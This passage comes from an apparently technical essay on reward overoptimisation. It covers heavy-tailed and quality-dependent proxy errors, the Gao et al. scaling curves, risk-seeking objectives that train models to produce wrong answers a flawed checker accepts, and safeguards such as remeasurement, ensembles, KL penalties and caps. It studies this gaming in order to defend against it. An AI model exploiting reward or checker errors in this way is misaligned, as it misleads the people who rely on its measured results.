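The power-law error has the smallest standard deviation, 0.87 against 1 for the other two. It does no harm under mild selection, so a small test could easily miss the problem.

A KL penalty doesn't rule out this failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target average, however high, some sampler reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Under the power-law distribution above, the average reward is 1.5. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1 per cent increases the average to 16.5, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.001 per cent increases the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all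 the apparent gain is error. The result doesn't assume independence, but it shows only that such samplers exist, and training may never find them.

To see whether reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two models that predict human preferences. The scores of ordinary chatbot replies looked approximately normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found little to exploit. If 1 per cent of a chatbot's replies were the best text the search found, the divergence would be about 13 nats and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that its error is also light-tailed.

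### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors can also make a search fail if they are larger for some candidates than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and only candidates with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which have mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these candidates. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0. Quality actually levels off at 1, because candidates with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

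If instead only candidates worth between −1 and 0 have these errors, average quality rises with score and then falls. Candidates that score above 1 are worth about 0.9 on average, but those that score above 5 are worth about −0.35, less than a candidate picked at random. This could happen in a kernel search if a flaw in the timing code affected only mediocre kernels.

### The measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that this model had labelled. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using either best of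 N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the true reward.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original sampler, these formulas fitted the true reward:

best of N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. It implies that the gain disappears at four times the divergence at which the true reward peaks. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, the gain would reach zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. This is well beyond the tested range of about 10 nats.

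Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

The reward models they tested had light tails, so Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains these curves. Whatever the cause, the experiment can't show where its stand-in for human judgement differs from what people want.

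*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### What later work adds

More preference data lets a search push harder before the true reward falls, but the allowance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as independent draws with normally distributed true rewards. If the data contain M comparisons and the sampler may diverge by at most K nats from the original, the average true reward can rise by no more than

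σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this ceiling. With p = 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M under both best of N and exponential tilting. Log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but √M fitted much worse. They located each peak using the true rewards, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

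This experiment tilts a fixed set of responses. Training with a risk-seeking objective brings another danger when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. The next table shows the weight that each objective gives to raising the acceptance rate on a hard problem and on an easy one.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 0.1% | 50% |
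| Answers the checker accepts | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 9% | 99% |
| Weight, expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| Weight, entropic with β = 2 | 3.0 | 0.76 |
| Weight, pass@8 | 7.4 | 0.06 |
| Weight, exact log-probability | 91 | 2.0 |

The risk-seeking objectives give most weight to the hard problem, where about ten of every eleven accepted answers are wrong. The extra weight that helps a model learn from rare successes can therefore also train it to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Checking rare successes a second time would take little work, because there are few of them.

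*Soft best of N* draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). Keeping β finite, instead of always taking the highest score, can limit the damage when that score is an error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives upper bounds on how far soft and ordinary best of N fall short of the best policy for the true reward. When optimising the proxy hurts true quality, the bound for soft best of N can be smaller. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller shortfall, but soft selection did reduce overoptimisation in an experiment with a weak reward model.

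### Safeguards for the winner

An exact verifier removes scoring error, so choosing the highest score selects only for measured quality. But the verifier checks only what its rules require. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel met the competition's accuracy tolerance, but the organisers were still concerned about its use of 16-bit numbers.

For noisy scores, the simplest remedy is to measure the finalists again. In the normal example, a fresh measurement of the winner averages 2.3 instead of 4.6. Measuring all 1,000 candidates twice and choosing by the average would find one worth about 2.6. Remeasuring only a shortlist gives part of that improvement with far fewer tests. If the second round decides the winner, the winner's score in that round is also inflated by selection, and an unbiased estimate needs a third measurement.

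Yuksekgonul and colleagues computed several of their final scores on separate data. For the AtCoder contests, they trained on locally generated cases, chose the best program and submitted it to the official private tests. For denoising, they trained on pancreas data and reported results on blood and lung data. They timed MLA-Decode kernels ten times on each of three machines, and a different kernel was fastest on each machine. A search that used only one machine could easily have selected a kernel that was faster only because of that machine's quirks.

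Testing on new data can't correct a metric that measures the wrong thing. The denoising program includes steps that optimise the benchmark's metric directly, and results on the held-out datasets are scored with that same metric. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore warn that a high score does not guarantee biological validity in later analyses.

When further tests are too expensive, the searcher can adjust the scores. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards the average, more strongly the less reliable the score is. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. A candidate that scores 4.6 with an error standard deviation of 1 then has an estimated quality of 2.3. One that scores 3.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.3 has an estimated quality of 3.2, so the searcher should prefer it.

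*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a related rule for best of N, *pessimistic* selection, which marks down candidates with uncertain scores. This is the reverse of an exploration bonus, but a search can use both, because uncertainty about a candidate is a reason to test it, since the test may reveal something, and to avoid deploying it untested.

Averaging several reward models also reduces error if their errors differ. With four models whose errors are independent and have standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would be worth 2.9. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be worth 2.5, and even an unlimited number of such models would raise that only to 2.6. Models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it.

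A KL penalty is most useful when the proxy is reliable near the original sampler and gets worse further away. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted much like stopping early and did not increase the true reward at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Jiralerspong and colleagues give a precise account of the protection. Let δ be the true reward minus the proxy reward. Maximising the average proxy reward minus KL(q, π)/β is equivalent to preparing for the worst δ that satisfies

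E_π[exp(−βδ)] ≤ 1.

A smaller β allows larger errors, so capping β makes the search more cautious. If the searcher uses an entropy bonus instead, the corresponding condition replaces the average with a sum over the possible choices, so with more than one choice, every δ must be positive. An entropy bonus therefore accounts only for candidates that are better than they look and does not help against false high scores.

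In TTT-Discover, the KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original weights, but it doesn't correct scores in the archive. A solution with a false high score can stay there as a starting point for further attempts, and its parent keeps the false score as its Q(s). Remeasuring a record before adding it to the archive would prevent this more directly than a stronger penalty.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can also hide real breakthroughs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that ignores huge gains and losses because its reward is capped. A cap is safer when there is a known limit, such as a processor's maximum speed.

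### The cost of failed trials

Seeking extremes can also lower the average and make the worst results worse, even when every score is exact. Over 64 draws, sampler B's expected best result is 0.15 higher than sampler A's, but its expected total reward is 12.8 lower. B's expected worst result is −0.07, compared with 0.48 for A.

The entropic objective with a positive β depends very little on how bad a failure is. A gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has J_β = 0.551 at β = 5. If each failure gave −1,000 instead of 0, the average reward would fall from 0.1 to about −900, but J_β would fall only to 0.539. Max@k also gives little weight to bad failures, because it counts only the best of the k attempts.

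This is harmless when a failed trial is a program that runs in isolation and is then deleted, and nobody uses the sampler after the search. If someone later deployed the sampler to write kernels on request, its average quality and its failures would matter.

When trials act on the world, a failed trial can do harm that another trial's success doesn't undo. A patient who receives a harmful dose isn't helped when another patient responds well, a robot that breaks may get no further attempts, and a trading program pays for every losing trade. The searcher should therefore include the harm from every trial in the objective or limit the probability of serious harm, as Moldovan and Abbeel's risk-averse planner limits the chance of a very long journey. Where a good simulator exists, the searcher can seek extremes inside it and apply the stricter objective to the few candidates that go on to real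 trials. Simulator errors then become the main danger, because the candidates that reach patients or machines are the ones whose simulated scores are most likely to be too high.
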